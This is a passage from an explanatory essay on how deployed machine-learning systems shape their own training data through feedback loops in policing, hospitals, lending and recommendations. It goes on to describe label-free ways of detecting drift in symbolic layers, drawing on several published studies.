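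Another reply was that a modular system lets designers train each part for a job that people have defined, instead of training the whole system for the final result. A fixed method of inference also limits what the system can compute, which leaves less to inspect. The response in the post's discussion was that this makes such systems more interpretable to a degree but doesn't solve the main problem of matching the internals to the world.

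A model's size also affects how easy it is to interpret. A later reviewer of the post called its title too strong. If one model solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters and another needs 5,000, the smaller one is plainly easier to interpret. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is easy to interpret. The reviewer suggested saying instead that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

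The experiments on shortcuts support Wentworth's point about names. The driving network would have learned the same thing whether its designers called the symbol "red light" or "x7". But structure can still be useful when the names are right. The Pong agent had almost perfect symbols, and its readable rules exposed a serious fault. People can also use a name to decide what to test, which they can't do with an unlabelled neuron.

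### Checking what a symbol means

The most direct test compares a symbol with human labels on a sample of inputs. The sample has to include cases where the thing the symbol names and the things the network is likely to confuse with it appear separately. For example, an image of a pedestrian at a green light can show whether the network confuses pedestrians with red lights, while an image containing both a pedestrian and a red light can't. Average accuracy may hide this confusion. If an otherwise accurate "red light" symbol also turns on for pedestrians, and 5 percent of images show a pedestrian without a red light, the symbol is still right 95 percent of the time.

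Another measure, concept collapse, records how far the network merges different combinations of symbols into one. It doesn't detect clean swaps, such as the inverted switches, but swaps are easier to repair than merged symbols. Once people discover that the network consistently outputs 4 for 8 and 8 for 4, they can exchange the names. Renaming can't separate two different digits if the network outputs 6 for both.

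Without labels, a team can train several networks and compare their symbols. If the task allows no shortcuts, all networks that fit the data perfectly must agree, so any disagreement between them means a shortcut exists. Networks that agree may still have all learned the same wrong reading.

### What this does to a drift monitor

A drift monitor that counts symbols also depends on those symbols matching what they are named for. Suppose 20 percent of images show a red light, 10 percent show a pedestrian, the two are independent, and the "red light" symbol activates for either. The monitor records red lights in 28 percent of images. If the share of images with pedestrians doubles, that figure rises to 36 percent. The resulting alarm reflects a real change, but it leads engineers to check the traffic lights when the change was in pedestrians.

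With inverted or swapped symbols, an alarm can still go off on time and mislead people only about the cause, but merged symbols can prevent the alarm. If pedestrians become more common while red lights become rarer, the total for the merged symbol may stay at 28 percent. Checking the car's decisions won't help either, because the car stops correctly for both pedestrians and red lights until a change in the rules or surroundings exposes the error.

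Retraining can cause the opposite problem, an alarm when nothing outside the network has changed. Two training runs may produce networks that are equally accurate but rely on different shortcuts, so the hospital's daily count of patients who live alone could jump after an update. Staff can test for this by running the old and new networks on the same stored notes. Because the notes are identical, any difference in the counts must come from the networks.

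## How a deployed system changes its own data

Comparing two networks on stored notes can't show whether the patients have changed or whether the hospital caused any change by acting on the system's predictions.

In the invented hospital, a prediction prompts a phone call, the call changes the patient's outcome, and the hospital refits the table using the new record. The symbols can be correct and the table readable at every step, but the refitted figure of 20 percent is the risk for patients who get a call, and readers will take it for the risk without a call.

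### Where the loop changes the data

Some decisions change only which outcomes are recorded. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether prisoners reoffend only if it releases them. Rejected applicants might be as likely to repay as before, but the bank has no data on them. Fybish and Susnjak also describe loops in which a group's share of the data shrinks with each round of training until, in extreme cases, the group disappears from it.

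Other decisions change the outcomes themselves. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to an applicant with a high predicted risk of default, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the bank could address this by predicting the risk separately for each interest rate, but describes customers who change their finances to suit the model as a harder problem.

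Those customers are part of a third kind of loop, in which people adapt to the system. The hospital could face it too. Fybish and Susnjak imagine a patient who knows that high-risk patients get extra care and so exaggerates a lack of social support at the discharge interview. People can also adapt without deceiving anyone. When a navigation app recommends the fastest route out of a concert, enough drivers may follow the advice to make that route slow.

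### Two districts with the same crime

A policing example shows how a recording loop works. Two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police start with 60 recorded crimes from district A and 40 from district B. They send out 100 patrols a day, and in each district, one patrol in ten finds a crime.

If the police assign patrols in proportion to recorded crimes, 60 patrols go to district A and find 6 crimes, and 40 go to district B and find 4. The records are now 66 and 44, so A still has 60 percent. If the police instead send every patrol to the district with more recorded crimes, they add 10 crimes a day to A's records and none to B's.

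| Day | Proportional patrols: records in A and B | A's share | All patrols to the higher district: records in A and B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 and 40 | 60% | 60 and 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 120 and 80 | 60% | 160 and 40 | 80% |
| 100 | 660 and 440 | 60% | 1,060 and 40 | 96% |

The proportional rule keeps the original error indefinitely, and the other rule pushes A's share toward 100 percent. Anyone can read either rule in a few seconds, but they couldn't tell from the rule or the records that the two districts are equally safe.

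The constant 60 percent is only an average. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues model the process as an urn with a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the police draw a ball, visit the district of that color, put the ball back, and add another of the same color if they find a crime. When crime rates are equal, the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. Starting with 60 red and 40 black, about 95 percent of cities would end up with 50 to 70 percent of patrols in A. Starting with 6 and 4, the range would be 30 to 86 percent, so a few early arrests could shape the pattern permanently.

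Ensign and colleagues prove that, under the proportional rule, one district eventually gets all the patrols if the crime rates differ at all, and they give the example of rates of 10 and 11 percent. The proof doesn't cover how long this takes, and it can be extremely slow. At those rates, if both districts start with 50 records, the district with the higher rate gets 60 percent of the patrols after about 7,200 recorded crimes on the model's average path, and 90 percent only after more than a trillion.

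The feedback loop speeds up when the differences between areas are larger and when the system trains on a shorter period of data. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland with 609 and 379 past incidents and an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. Each record had a 1 percent chance of being dropped every day, to imitate software that trains only on recent data. The first area should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols, but its share moved toward 100 percent over 1,000 simulated days.

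Reports from residents reduce the problem, because people call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. When reported and discovered crimes had equal weight, the share still settled too high, but only by three points, at about 60 percent by the paper's formula. This estimate assumes that residents report crime at the true rate everywhere, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

Ensign and colleagues also found a simple remedy for the feedback that discovered crimes cause. It filters the training data, leaving out a larger share of the crimes discovered in a district the more likely police were to patrol it, and needs no access to the program's rules. In the first example, the filter would keep 40 percent of the crimes discovered in A and 60 percent of those in B. That adds 2.4 crimes a day to each district's record, so the records gradually even out. Ensign and colleagues tested the filter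 in one-year simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program. PredPol's predictions had varied wildly from run to run, but with the filter they fluctuated around the correct ratio.

PredPol's rules are easy to read. Each area has a base rate of crime, and every recent crime adds a boost that fades with time, like the aftershocks of an earthquake. But the data contain only incidents that residents reported or police discovered, and Ensign and colleagues criticize the program for treating these as the amount of crime. The variable named "crime rate" therefore reflects recorded incidents rather than all crime, a problem that gets worse as patrols concentrate in one place and that a reader could not detect from the formula.

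The difference between the two patrol rules also matters when models label data. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) describes photos of female health workers who could be doctors or nurses, in a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors. A model that always picks the likelier label will label every new ambiguous photo "nurse". If people post these labels online and developers train the next model on them, the imbalance grows. A model that labels a random two-thirds of the ambiguous photos "nurse" keeps the ratio steady.

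Adding fresh human labels in each round limits how much bias can build up. Taori and Hashimoto prove that if one round of training adds at most δ of bias, the total stays below δ(*m* + *k*)/*m*, where *m* and *k* are the numbers of new examples that humans and the model label in each round. For example, if humans label one example for every four the model labels, and each round adds at most 2 percentage points of bias, the total stays below 10 percentage points.

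### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues put all these loops into one mathematical framework. Write θ for a model's parameters, such as the four risks in the hospital's table, and *D*(θ) for the distribution of the data that people collect after they deploy that model. Ordinary machine learning treats this distribution as fixed. Here it depends on θ, so the model's true cost is its average loss on the data it brings about:

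PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)} ℓ(*Z*; θ)

*Z* is a case with its inputs and outcome, and ℓ is the loss, a measure of the model's error on that case. Retraining, however, minimizes the loss on data that the previous model influenced:

θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_t)} ℓ(*Z*; θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

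ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, is the most the data can shift per unit change in the parameters. The lower limit on the loss's curvature, γ, measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from the best fit. The smoothness constant, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1. If any one of these conditions does not hold, retraining can fail to converge.

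Suppose the hospital's nurses give more time to patients with a higher predicted risk. Without calls, 35 percent of heart-failure patients who live alone would return to the hospital. Each predicted percentage point lowers the actual rate by half a point, so ε is 0.5. For squared error, γ/β is 1, so the condition holds. The yearly figures in the table would be 35, 17.5, 26.3, 21.9 and 24.1 percent, converging to 23.3. If each predicted point lowered the rate by a full point, ε would be 1 and the figures would keep alternating between 35 and 0 percent.

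The hospital's original rule, which calls everyone with a predicted risk of 30 percent or more, does not settle either. At the threshold, a tiny increase in predicted risk cuts the readmission rate by 15 points, so no finite ε is large enough. Once a refitted table stops the calls, the rate returns to 35 percent. The next refit restarts them, and the cycle repeats. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example in which retraining likewise alternates between 1 and 0 indefinitely. Thresholds make a rule easy to read but also prone to such jumps.

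Including older data in retraining can reduce the swings. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining on earlier datasets along with the newest one converges for a wider class of problems than retraining on the newest alone. In the example that alternated between 35 and 0 percent, refitting on all past years together gives 17.5 percent, and the table stays there.

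Another option is to choose among several models at random. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) cites a recent proof that a random mixture of models can come close to stability no matter how the data respond. With the 30 percent threshold, the hospital could phone a randomly chosen third of these patients. The average readmission rate for the whole group would then be 30 percent, so a table with that figure would be correct.

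A model can be stable under retraining and still be a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest possible performative risk. In medicine, a model can be stable and accurate because it causes the deaths it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model predicts a 9 percent chance of survival. Doctors reserve a machine that oxygenates the blood for patients with at least a 10 percent chance, so this patient doesn't get it and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts 0 percent. Further retraining will not change that, even if the machines improve enough to save these patients.

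*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) describes the general limit of this process. When people rely heavily on predictions and follow them closely, the data increasingly reflect the predictions, so the prediction errors can shrink toward zero and a model judged by its errors would appear to improve.

### When the world also changes by itself

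The framework assumes that only the deployed model changes the data, but new drugs and ageing towns change them too. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the two sources:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) *D*(θ) + α_t *P_t*

*P_t* is the part of the data that the model doesn't affect, which can change over time, and α_t is its share. Retraining now works as long as ε < γ/((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest share in any period. If at least half the data come from outside the loop, retraining works at up to twice the sensitivity. If half the records in the example that alternated between 35 and 0 came from a similar hospital that makes no calls, the refitted table would converge to 23.3 percent.

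Outside data help only if they change slowly. The stable model moves whenever *P_t* does, and Lee and Zrnic prove an upper bound on the total excess loss that grows with the total distance the stable model moves. If treatment for heart failure changed every year, a model refitted yearly would always be a year behind.

This makes it hard to decide how much old data to keep. A hospital that has just adopted a new drug should probably rely on recent records, but its own decisions have affected those records most.

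### Hospital models that learn from their own mistakes

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated a self-fulfilling loop using the records of 31,269 intensive-care patients. The models predicted which patients would die. Whenever a model wrongly predicted a death and the doctor trusted it, the simulation assumed that the patient got palliative care instead of treatment and died. The false alarm then entered the training data as a correct prediction.

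One model, a logistic regression, began with a false positive rate of 20 percent, meaning that it raised an alarm for one in five survivors. Over about 50 updates this rate kept rising, while the AUC stayed stable. If all patients' scores rise together, their ranking and therefore the AUC stay the same, but more survivors cross the alarm threshold. Adam and colleagues reset the threshold after every update to keep the rate at 20 percent, but the records they used listed many false alarms as deaths. They saw the increase only because they also tested the model on patients whose records the loop had not altered.

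AUC was not always stable. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the loop lowered the updated model's AUC below that of a model not updated since 1997. Without the loop, the updated model had the higher AUC.

The choice of training data also made a large difference. For the logistic regression, refitting on all the data, including data from before deployment, was among the best options, and refitting on only the past year was among the worst. Earlier research had recommended using only the past year because that adapted fastest when the hospital changed its record system. Doctors' skepticism also helped, because a false alarm can't lead to a death if the doctor ignores it. For the tree-based models, removing all patients with a predicted death from the new training data worked nearly as well as removing only the false labels, which a real hospital couldn't identify. Adam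 and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis, and real doctors' mistakes would rarely be so consistently fatal.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the opposite loop, in which predictions save lives. They set the model to catch 90 percent of deaths in intensive care. They assumed that doctors prevented 5 percent of the deaths it correctly predicted, and that 1 percent of the patients it correctly cleared came to harm through neglect. After one round of retraining, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 and the false positive rate rose from 56 to 73 percent. Part of the drop may come from the test records, in which a correct warning that saved a patient can look like a false alarm.

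A model can spoil the data for a different model. Vaid and colleagues also simulated doctors using predictions of kidney injury to prevent some of the resulting deaths, then trained a new model to predict death. When half the correct warnings worked, the new model's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its false positive rate rose from 37 to 46 percent. Someone who audited only the new model could miss the cause, even if that model was readable, because it came from how doctors had acted on the earlier model's predictions.

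Readable models had no advantage in these studies. Vaid and colleagues tested both a simple linear formula and XGBoost, a much less readable combination of decision trees, and XGBoost performed better throughout. A readable formula could still help people diagnose drift. In the logistic regression of Adam and colleagues, the ranking of patients hardly changed, so the constant term should reflect much of the change. A person comparing successive versions could notice that term rising, but would need other evidence to know whether patients were getting sicker or the feedback loop was adding false deaths to the data.

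Both teams simulated the loop, and real deployments rarely allow such clean comparisons, but the same problem has come up in practice. Scotland's health service gives family doctors a score for each patient's risk of emergency admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that doctors could already see scores from the third version, and might act on them, while the team was building the fourth.

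### Recommendations that create their own evidence

On a recommendation site, the outcome is usually a click, which the site can influence through what it shows. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a simulation that starts with an unbiased model. A recommendation raises the chance of a positive response by 20 percent, and withholding one lowers it by the same amount. As the model is repeatedly retrained on the responses, its error settles after about 10,000 steps at roughly 0.2 for one group of users and −0.2 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

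A retrained model can estimate users' interests wrongly and still predict their responses well, because its recommendations have already influenced those responses. A site that checked the model's predictions against clicks would therefore find few errors.

A symbolic layer in a feedback loop would gradually lose its grounding. A profile might contain the symbol "interested in gardening" for someone who clicked on gardening posts because the site kept showing them. The symbol would predict clicks accurately but no longer indicate an interest in gardening, unless users could see and correct their profiles.

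### Do readable rules invite gaming?

A readable rule tells people what to change. Perdomo and colleagues simulate this with a bank that uses logistic regression to predict default. Applicants can change some features, such as their number of open credit lines, but not others, such as their age. In the simulation, each applicant shifts the changeable features *x* by

*x*′ = *x* − ε*θ*

where θ contains the weights that the bank's formula gives to those features, and ε is larger when changes are cheap. Applicants therefore make the largest changes to the features with the largest weights. They could not do this so precisely without knowing the weights, which a readable formula would supply.

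The hospital's table would be easy to game in the same way. Suppose patients with heart failure learn that saying "I live alone" gets them a call. The risk is 35 percent for those who really live alone and 25 percent for those who don't. If as many patients lie as tell the truth, the average risk in the bottom row falls to 30 percent, even before counting the effect of the calls. If any more lie, a refit ends the calls for everyone. The network would have read each note correctly, since the patients did say they live alone.

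This is an argument against publishing a rule to the people it affects, not against letting nurses or auditors read it. Secrecy protects the rule only partly, since people can also learn from experience what a system rewards. Many feedback loops also occur whether or not the rule is public. Patrols can distort the crime records even if nobody knows PredPol's formula, and the nurse's calls prevent readmissions even if patients have never seen the table.

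A stronger reply is that gaming does harm only when a rule rewards something that doesn't affect the outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a model that predicts students' success partly from the number of books at home. A family that learns of this can buy books without reading them. If reading improves results and the model instead used how much a student reads, the easiest way to score better would be to read more. The bank simulation excludes this kind of improvement because it assumes that applicants change their features without becoming more likely to repay. If a rule were based on real causes, changing the features would also change the outcome, and publishing the rule would show people how to improve.

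Such rules are hard to write because designers need evidence about causes, which ordinary records often can't supply. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data was a real and readable correlation, but asthma did not protect anyone. The system must also measure the cause in a way that people can't easily fake, and both students' reading time and patients' loneliness can be exaggerated.

A rule's effect also depends on what it rewards. A bank rewards applicants for looking safe, so a rule based on causes encourages them to become safer. The hospital, however, gives help to patients who look ill or isolated. Even if living alone causes readmissions, a rule that rewards it gives patients no reason to get better. The hospital would do better to verify the symbol for living alone, for example by asking who will drive the patient home.

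### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after their release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses, including credit scoring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as some medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

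The provision's wording fits some loops better than others. Police software clearly continues to learn if it retrains itself every night on the arrests it led to, though whether it counts as high-risk depends on its exact use. A hospital that refits a four-line table by hand once a year might fall outside the provision, even though its loop works the same way. The phrase "biased outputs" also poorly describes the hospital's problem. The original prediction of 35 percent was correct, and the records became misleading because the nurses acted on it successfully.

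## Measuring drift at the symbolic layer

The symbols are available on the day of discharge, but the hypothetical hospital must wait thirty days to learn whether a patient has come back. By then, the nurses' calls have changed some of the outcomes. Researchers call a monitor label-free if it needs only the inputs and the values the system produces, not the outcomes.

### What a monitor can count

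The simplest measure of drift is how often each symbol is on. If the network marks 30 percent of patients as living alone in one period and 36 percent in a later one, something about the patients or their notes has probably changed.

A monitor can also count how often each rule, or each row of the table, decides a case. These activation rates can change even when each symbol's frequency stays the same. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients, 400 have heart failure and 300 live alone. If the two are unrelated, 120 patients fall in the bottom row and get a call. If living alone then becomes more common among heart-failure patients and rarer among everyone else, the bottom row could grow to 200 patients while the totals stay at 400 and 300. A monitor that tested each symbol separately would miss this two-thirds rise in calls.

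A third count covers constraint violations, such as patients whom the network marks as living both alone and in a nursing home. No patient can do both, so a rise in violations means the network is misreading notes or the notes contain errors. The other counts can't distinguish these problems from a change in the patients. But a network that misreads notes consistently may never break a constraint, and if designers allow it to output only one of the two symbols, the count is always zero.

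The hospital can also learn a new set of rules in each period and compare it with the previous set. This usually requires outcomes for the rules to predict. The hospital can do it without outcomes only if the rules describe the network's own decisions.

### Testing whether a rise is more than chance

Suppose the rise from 30 to 36 percent comes from two windows of 1,000 patients each. The standard test divides the difference by the amount of variation that chance alone would produce:

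*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √(*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of patients, and *p̄* is the share across both windows combined, which is 0.33. The result is 0.06/0.021, or about 2.85. If the true share had not changed, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 0.004.

That looks convincing for a single symbol, but less so when a hospital tests ten. At the usual threshold of 0.05, ten independent tests would have up to a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction limits this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. The rise in patients living alone still triggers an alarm at the ten-symbol threshold of 0.005, but it would not if the hospital tested twenty symbols, because the threshold would then be 0.0025.

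Long lists of symbols reduce leakage, and they make the monitor only modestly less sensitive. With twenty symbols, windows of about 1,125 patients would be enough to detect this rise. With 112, the number in the standard bird dataset, about 1,500 would be enough. A monitor that tested every pixel of a 64-by-64 image would need to correct for 4,096 tests.

The correction covers only one round of testing, so if the hospital repeats the whole procedure every week, it should expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes. Very large windows can also trigger alarms over small changes. With 100,000 patients in each window, a rise from 30 to 31 percent gives a *z* of 4.9 and passes every threshold above, although it hardly affects the nurses' work.

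A small probability also does not measure accuracy. If more patients really do live alone, and the four risks in the table are still correct, the alarm has detected a real change but the system's predictions are still accurate.

### Detecting changes in pictures of simple shapes

In *Failing Conceptually*, Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) ran tests of this kind on the symbols of concept bottleneck models. One of their two datasets, dSprites, contains white squares, ellipses and hearts that vary in size, rotation and position. The model had to name the shape. The other dataset, 3dshapes, contains colored scenes with a single object.

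The researchers changed the test images in various ways and compared three kinds of monitor. The first tested the predicted symbols. The second tested the final outputs of an ordinary classifier, which had been the best method in earlier work. The third compressed the pixels, without regard to the task, into at most a few dozen numbers and tested those. Each test used between 10 and 10,000 images, and the published detection rates are averages over 100 runs.

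When the researchers changed the size or position of the shapes, the monitor on the classifier's outputs never detected the change from the final answers and detected it from the probabilities only in some cases with many images. When the mix of shapes changed, the monitors on compressed pixels failed. The monitor on the symbols detected both kinds of change.

Wijaya and colleagues explain that an ordinary classifier tends to keep only the information that determines its output. It can identify a heart without recording the heart's size, whereas the symbols include size because people chose to include it. This also makes the result weaker evidence that symbols can warn of failure, because a change that leaves a shape classifier's outputs unchanged has probably not harmed it.

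The method also ranks the symbols by how much they changed. If *t_i* is the test statistic for symbol *i*, its shift score is

score_i = *t_i* / Σ_l *t_l*

In the hospital, the statistic could be *z*². It is 8.1 for "lives alone" and would be 0.2 for "heart failure" if that symbol rose from 40 to 41 percent, so "lives alone" would get a score of 0.98. The scores always add up to 1, so a symbol can score high even when nothing has changed. For example, statistics of 0.2 and 0.01 are both well within chance, but the first would get a score of 0.95. The score is useful only after a test has shown that something changed.

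In the experiments, the scores identified the right symbols: shape when the mix of shapes changed, size when the sizes changed, and the two coordinates when the researchers moved the images. The conditions were favorable, because the researchers had chosen changes that corresponded to symbols on the list and the model's accuracy on dSprites was 100 percent for size and shape and 87 to 88 percent for position, though only 52 percent for rotation.

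### Comparing rules from different periods

Malware is a natural test for comparing rule sets because its developers keep changing it to escape detection. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* trained a new decision tree in each period and measured how much each feature mattered to its rules. For each rule, a feature's score is the fraction of the rule's conditions that test it. Suppose one rule has one condition on a file's entropy and one on its imported libraries, and another rule tests only the libraries. The libraries score 1.5 points out of 2, or 75 percent. If that share falls to 25 percent in the next period, the rules have changed a lot.

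The study then tested whether these changes correlated with a change in accuracy in the next period. The table shows the average correlation across six malware families for the best measure in each setting.

| Task | Periods | Best average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Tell two malware families apart | Two months | 0.42 |
| Tell malware from harmless files | Two months | −0.22 |
| Tell malware from harmless files | Two weeks | 0.11 |
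| Tell two malware families apart | Bursts of activity | 0.04 to 0.09 |
| Tell malware from harmless files | Bursts of activity | 0.16 to 0.24 |

Only the first setting gave a positive correlation for every family, and it ranged from 0.09 to 0.81. When the task was to tell malware from harmless files, the same measure could have a correlation of 0.8 for one family and −0.85 for another, so an operator would not know whether a high reading was a good or bad sign. The results for bursts of activity were unstable because some were based on only three or four pairs of periods. All the figures also look somewhat better than they should because they come from the best of several measures.

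The comparison still did better on average than the other methods. With RIPPER, another program that learns rules, the best correlation was 0.33. Transcendent, a method that rejects individual files unlike those in the training data, reached 0.23 in one version and −0.08 in another. Transcendent was much better for some families and much worse for others, so the two approaches may work best together.

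Jurečková and Jureček (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis*, report a much higher success rate on an easier problem. They used a program that alters malware files until an existing detector accepts them as harmless. They then learned one set of rules from the original files and another from the altered ones. They measured the distance between the two sets as the share of files for which the sets gave different results. For comparison, they split each original family in half and measured the distance between the rules learned from each half.

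The monitor reports drift when the distance is above the midpoint between the typical distance within a family and the typical distance to its altered version. It was right in 92.08 percent of 480 trials. It made no mistakes on two of the six families but was wrong in 22.5 percent of the trials on DCRat, a program that gives attackers remote access.

Setting the threshold requires examples of the altered files, which nobody has before a real change. The method also assumes that someone has already assigned each file to the right family. The methods in both malware studies need labels to learn their rules, so they can't detect drift at a hospital that is still waiting for its outcomes.

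Rules also do not always explain a change in terms people understand. In the first study, the ten features include "lib_hash_52", a code that stands for imported libraries without naming them. An analyst who learns that this feature has become more important still has to find out which libraries it stands for.

### Using rules to explain a drift

In *Explaining Concept Drift via Neuro-Symbolic Rules*, Basci, Greco and colleagues assumed that other methods had already detected drift and found the affected images, and tried to explain what had changed.

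In one experiment, researchers trained a network to classify photographs of celebrities as male or not male, using training data that contained no men with earrings. The network was 98 percent accurate on ordinary photographs and 89 percent accurate on photographs of men with earrings. The researchers then fitted a decision tree to the network's answers, using 39 symbols such as "wearing lipstick" and "no beard". One rule classified a person with a beard, earrings and no lipstick as not male. A reader can see from this rule what went wrong. A version of the tree with 20 rules agreed with the network on about 90 percent of images.

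The researchers also counted how often each symbol appeared in the rule that applied to an image. "Wearing earrings" appeared for 19 percent of the ordinary images and all of the drifted ones. The absence of lipstick appeared for 97 percent of the drifted images, although it was only a side effect of selecting men. Wearing earrings, the right cause, therefore ranked first by a small margin.

These results are based on symbols that people labelled by hand. Basci and colleagues also built two programs to read the symbols from the network's internal activity. On ordinary images, the programs were about 76 and 83 percent accurate at detecting whether people wore earrings. On the drifted images, where everyone wore earrings, both scored zero, so they must have reported almost none. A monitor that counted this symbol would have recorded earrings becoming rarer even though they had become more common.

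Basci and colleagues attribute the failure to the small size of men's earrings. But the programs had never seen a man with earrings in training, so they could have learned that men don't wear them. In that case, the drift stopped the earring symbol from working, and people needed that symbol to diagnose the drift.

### Weighting each symbol by its influence

A change in a symbol is more worrying if the decision depends on that symbol. Attributions account for this. An attribution is a number that states how much one input contributed to one prediction. For a linear formula with independent inputs, a common version is

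attribution_i = *a_i*(*x_i* − *μ_i*)

where *a_i* is the input's weight, *x_i* its value and *μ_i* its average. Suppose "lives alone" has a weight of 1.2 and is on for 30 percent of patients. Its attribution is then 0.84 for those who live alone and −0.36 for everyone else. If the weight were zero, the attribution would be zero for everyone, and no change in the symbol could cause an alarm.

In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) train a second model to distinguish the first model's attributions on new data from those on old data. If the second model does no better than chance, the monitor reports no change. In one of their examples, a model adds two inputs, the first between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. If the two ranges swap, the attributions of both inputs change, but a monitor on the predictions detects nothing because the sums are distributed as before.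 In another example, the model ignores one input, and the attributions rightly stay the same when that input changes.

In a linear symbolic layer, these attributions are the symbols multiplied by their weights, so computing them requires no separate explanation method. That is a practical advantage, but the published tests used ordinary tables of data and no learned symbols.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compared this monitor with several others. In an artificial dataset, two inputs became increasingly correlated while each input's distribution stayed the same. In US income data, a growing share of people came from an ethnic group that was missing from the training data. The table gives the correlation between each monitor's reading and the size of the change, which should be high for a good monitor.

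| What the monitor tests | Artificial data | Income data, logistic regression | Income data, decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input separately | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| All inputs, with a classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Predictions, by distance | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, with a classifier | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| The model's uncertainty | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Attributions, with a classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

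Attributions were the most consistent, but their advantage is smaller than it looks in the first column. On the income data, the simplest test of each input did just as well as attributions. On the artificial data, the distance between old and new predictions came within 0.02 of them. The 0.18 for all inputs may also be due to a weak classifier, since the thesis used logistic regression, which can't detect a change in correlation from the raw inputs if every average stays the same.

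### Does the alarm come before the failure?

An alarm that correlates with the size of a change may not come early. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (Szandala and Raczkowski, 2026) tested whether an alarm came early in a system with no symbolic layer. An ordinary neural network classifies graphs (sets of points joined by links), and a second network estimates how important each link was to the classification. The monitor tracks these estimates.

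An early warning is possible if the classifier has a fallback. Suppose it can recognize a graph from either of two patterns, A or B. If A fades first, the predictions stay correct because B is still there, but the attributions move from A to B. The predictions fail only if B fades too, so the monitor has time to raise an alarm after the attributions move.

Szandala and Raczkowski had to solve two problems first. When a link disappears, its importance falls to zero whether or not the classifier relied on it, so they corrected for how often each kind of link occurs. Links also have no fixed names, so renumbering the points changed the raw measure by 0.69 even though the graphs were the same. The researchers grouped links by how well connected their endpoints are, which cut this false change to zero. Symbols such as "lives alone" already have stable names, as long as nobody retrains the underlying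 network.

The researchers measured failure by coverage, the share of cases in which the classifier's set of possible labels contains the right one. Coverage should be at least 90 percent, and failure begins when a detector finds that it has dropped. Lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and that moment, with 64 new graphs at each step. They registered their predictions in advance and ran each kind of drift 30 times.

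The first monitor tracks how much importance the originally important kinds of link have lost. It warned late of one kind of drift, so the researchers added a second that tracks how importance is spread across all kinds of link. The table gives median lead times in steps.

| What changes | First monitor | Both monitors |
|---|---|---|
| A's links thin out | +9 | +14.5 |
| A's points disappear | +13 | +13 |
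| A's points disappear and irrelevant links appear | +8 | +8 |
| A's links move to new points | −14 | +8.5 |
| A and B collapse together | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless extra links appear | No alarms in 30 runs | 1 alarm in 10 new runs |
| Background links multiply | No alarms in 30 runs | Alarms in 29 of 30 runs |

As predicted, the collapse was too sudden for a warning. The last row is a case of covariate drift, and coverage collapsed in all 30 runs. The first monitor missed every collapse because the classifier still relied on the same patterns. The second monitor detected nearly all of them, but only with lower specificity than the first.

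The lead times depended heavily on how accurate a classifier remained without pattern A. The researchers tested this by deleting the pattern from the original graphs. Eighteen of the 30 classifiers stayed above 96 percent accuracy, and their median lead was 20.5 steps. For the other twelve, the median was −3.5, meaning the alarm typically came after the failure. The 30 classifiers differed only through random variation in training. An operator could run the same check before deployment, but would need labelled data and would have to guess correctly which pattern will fade first.

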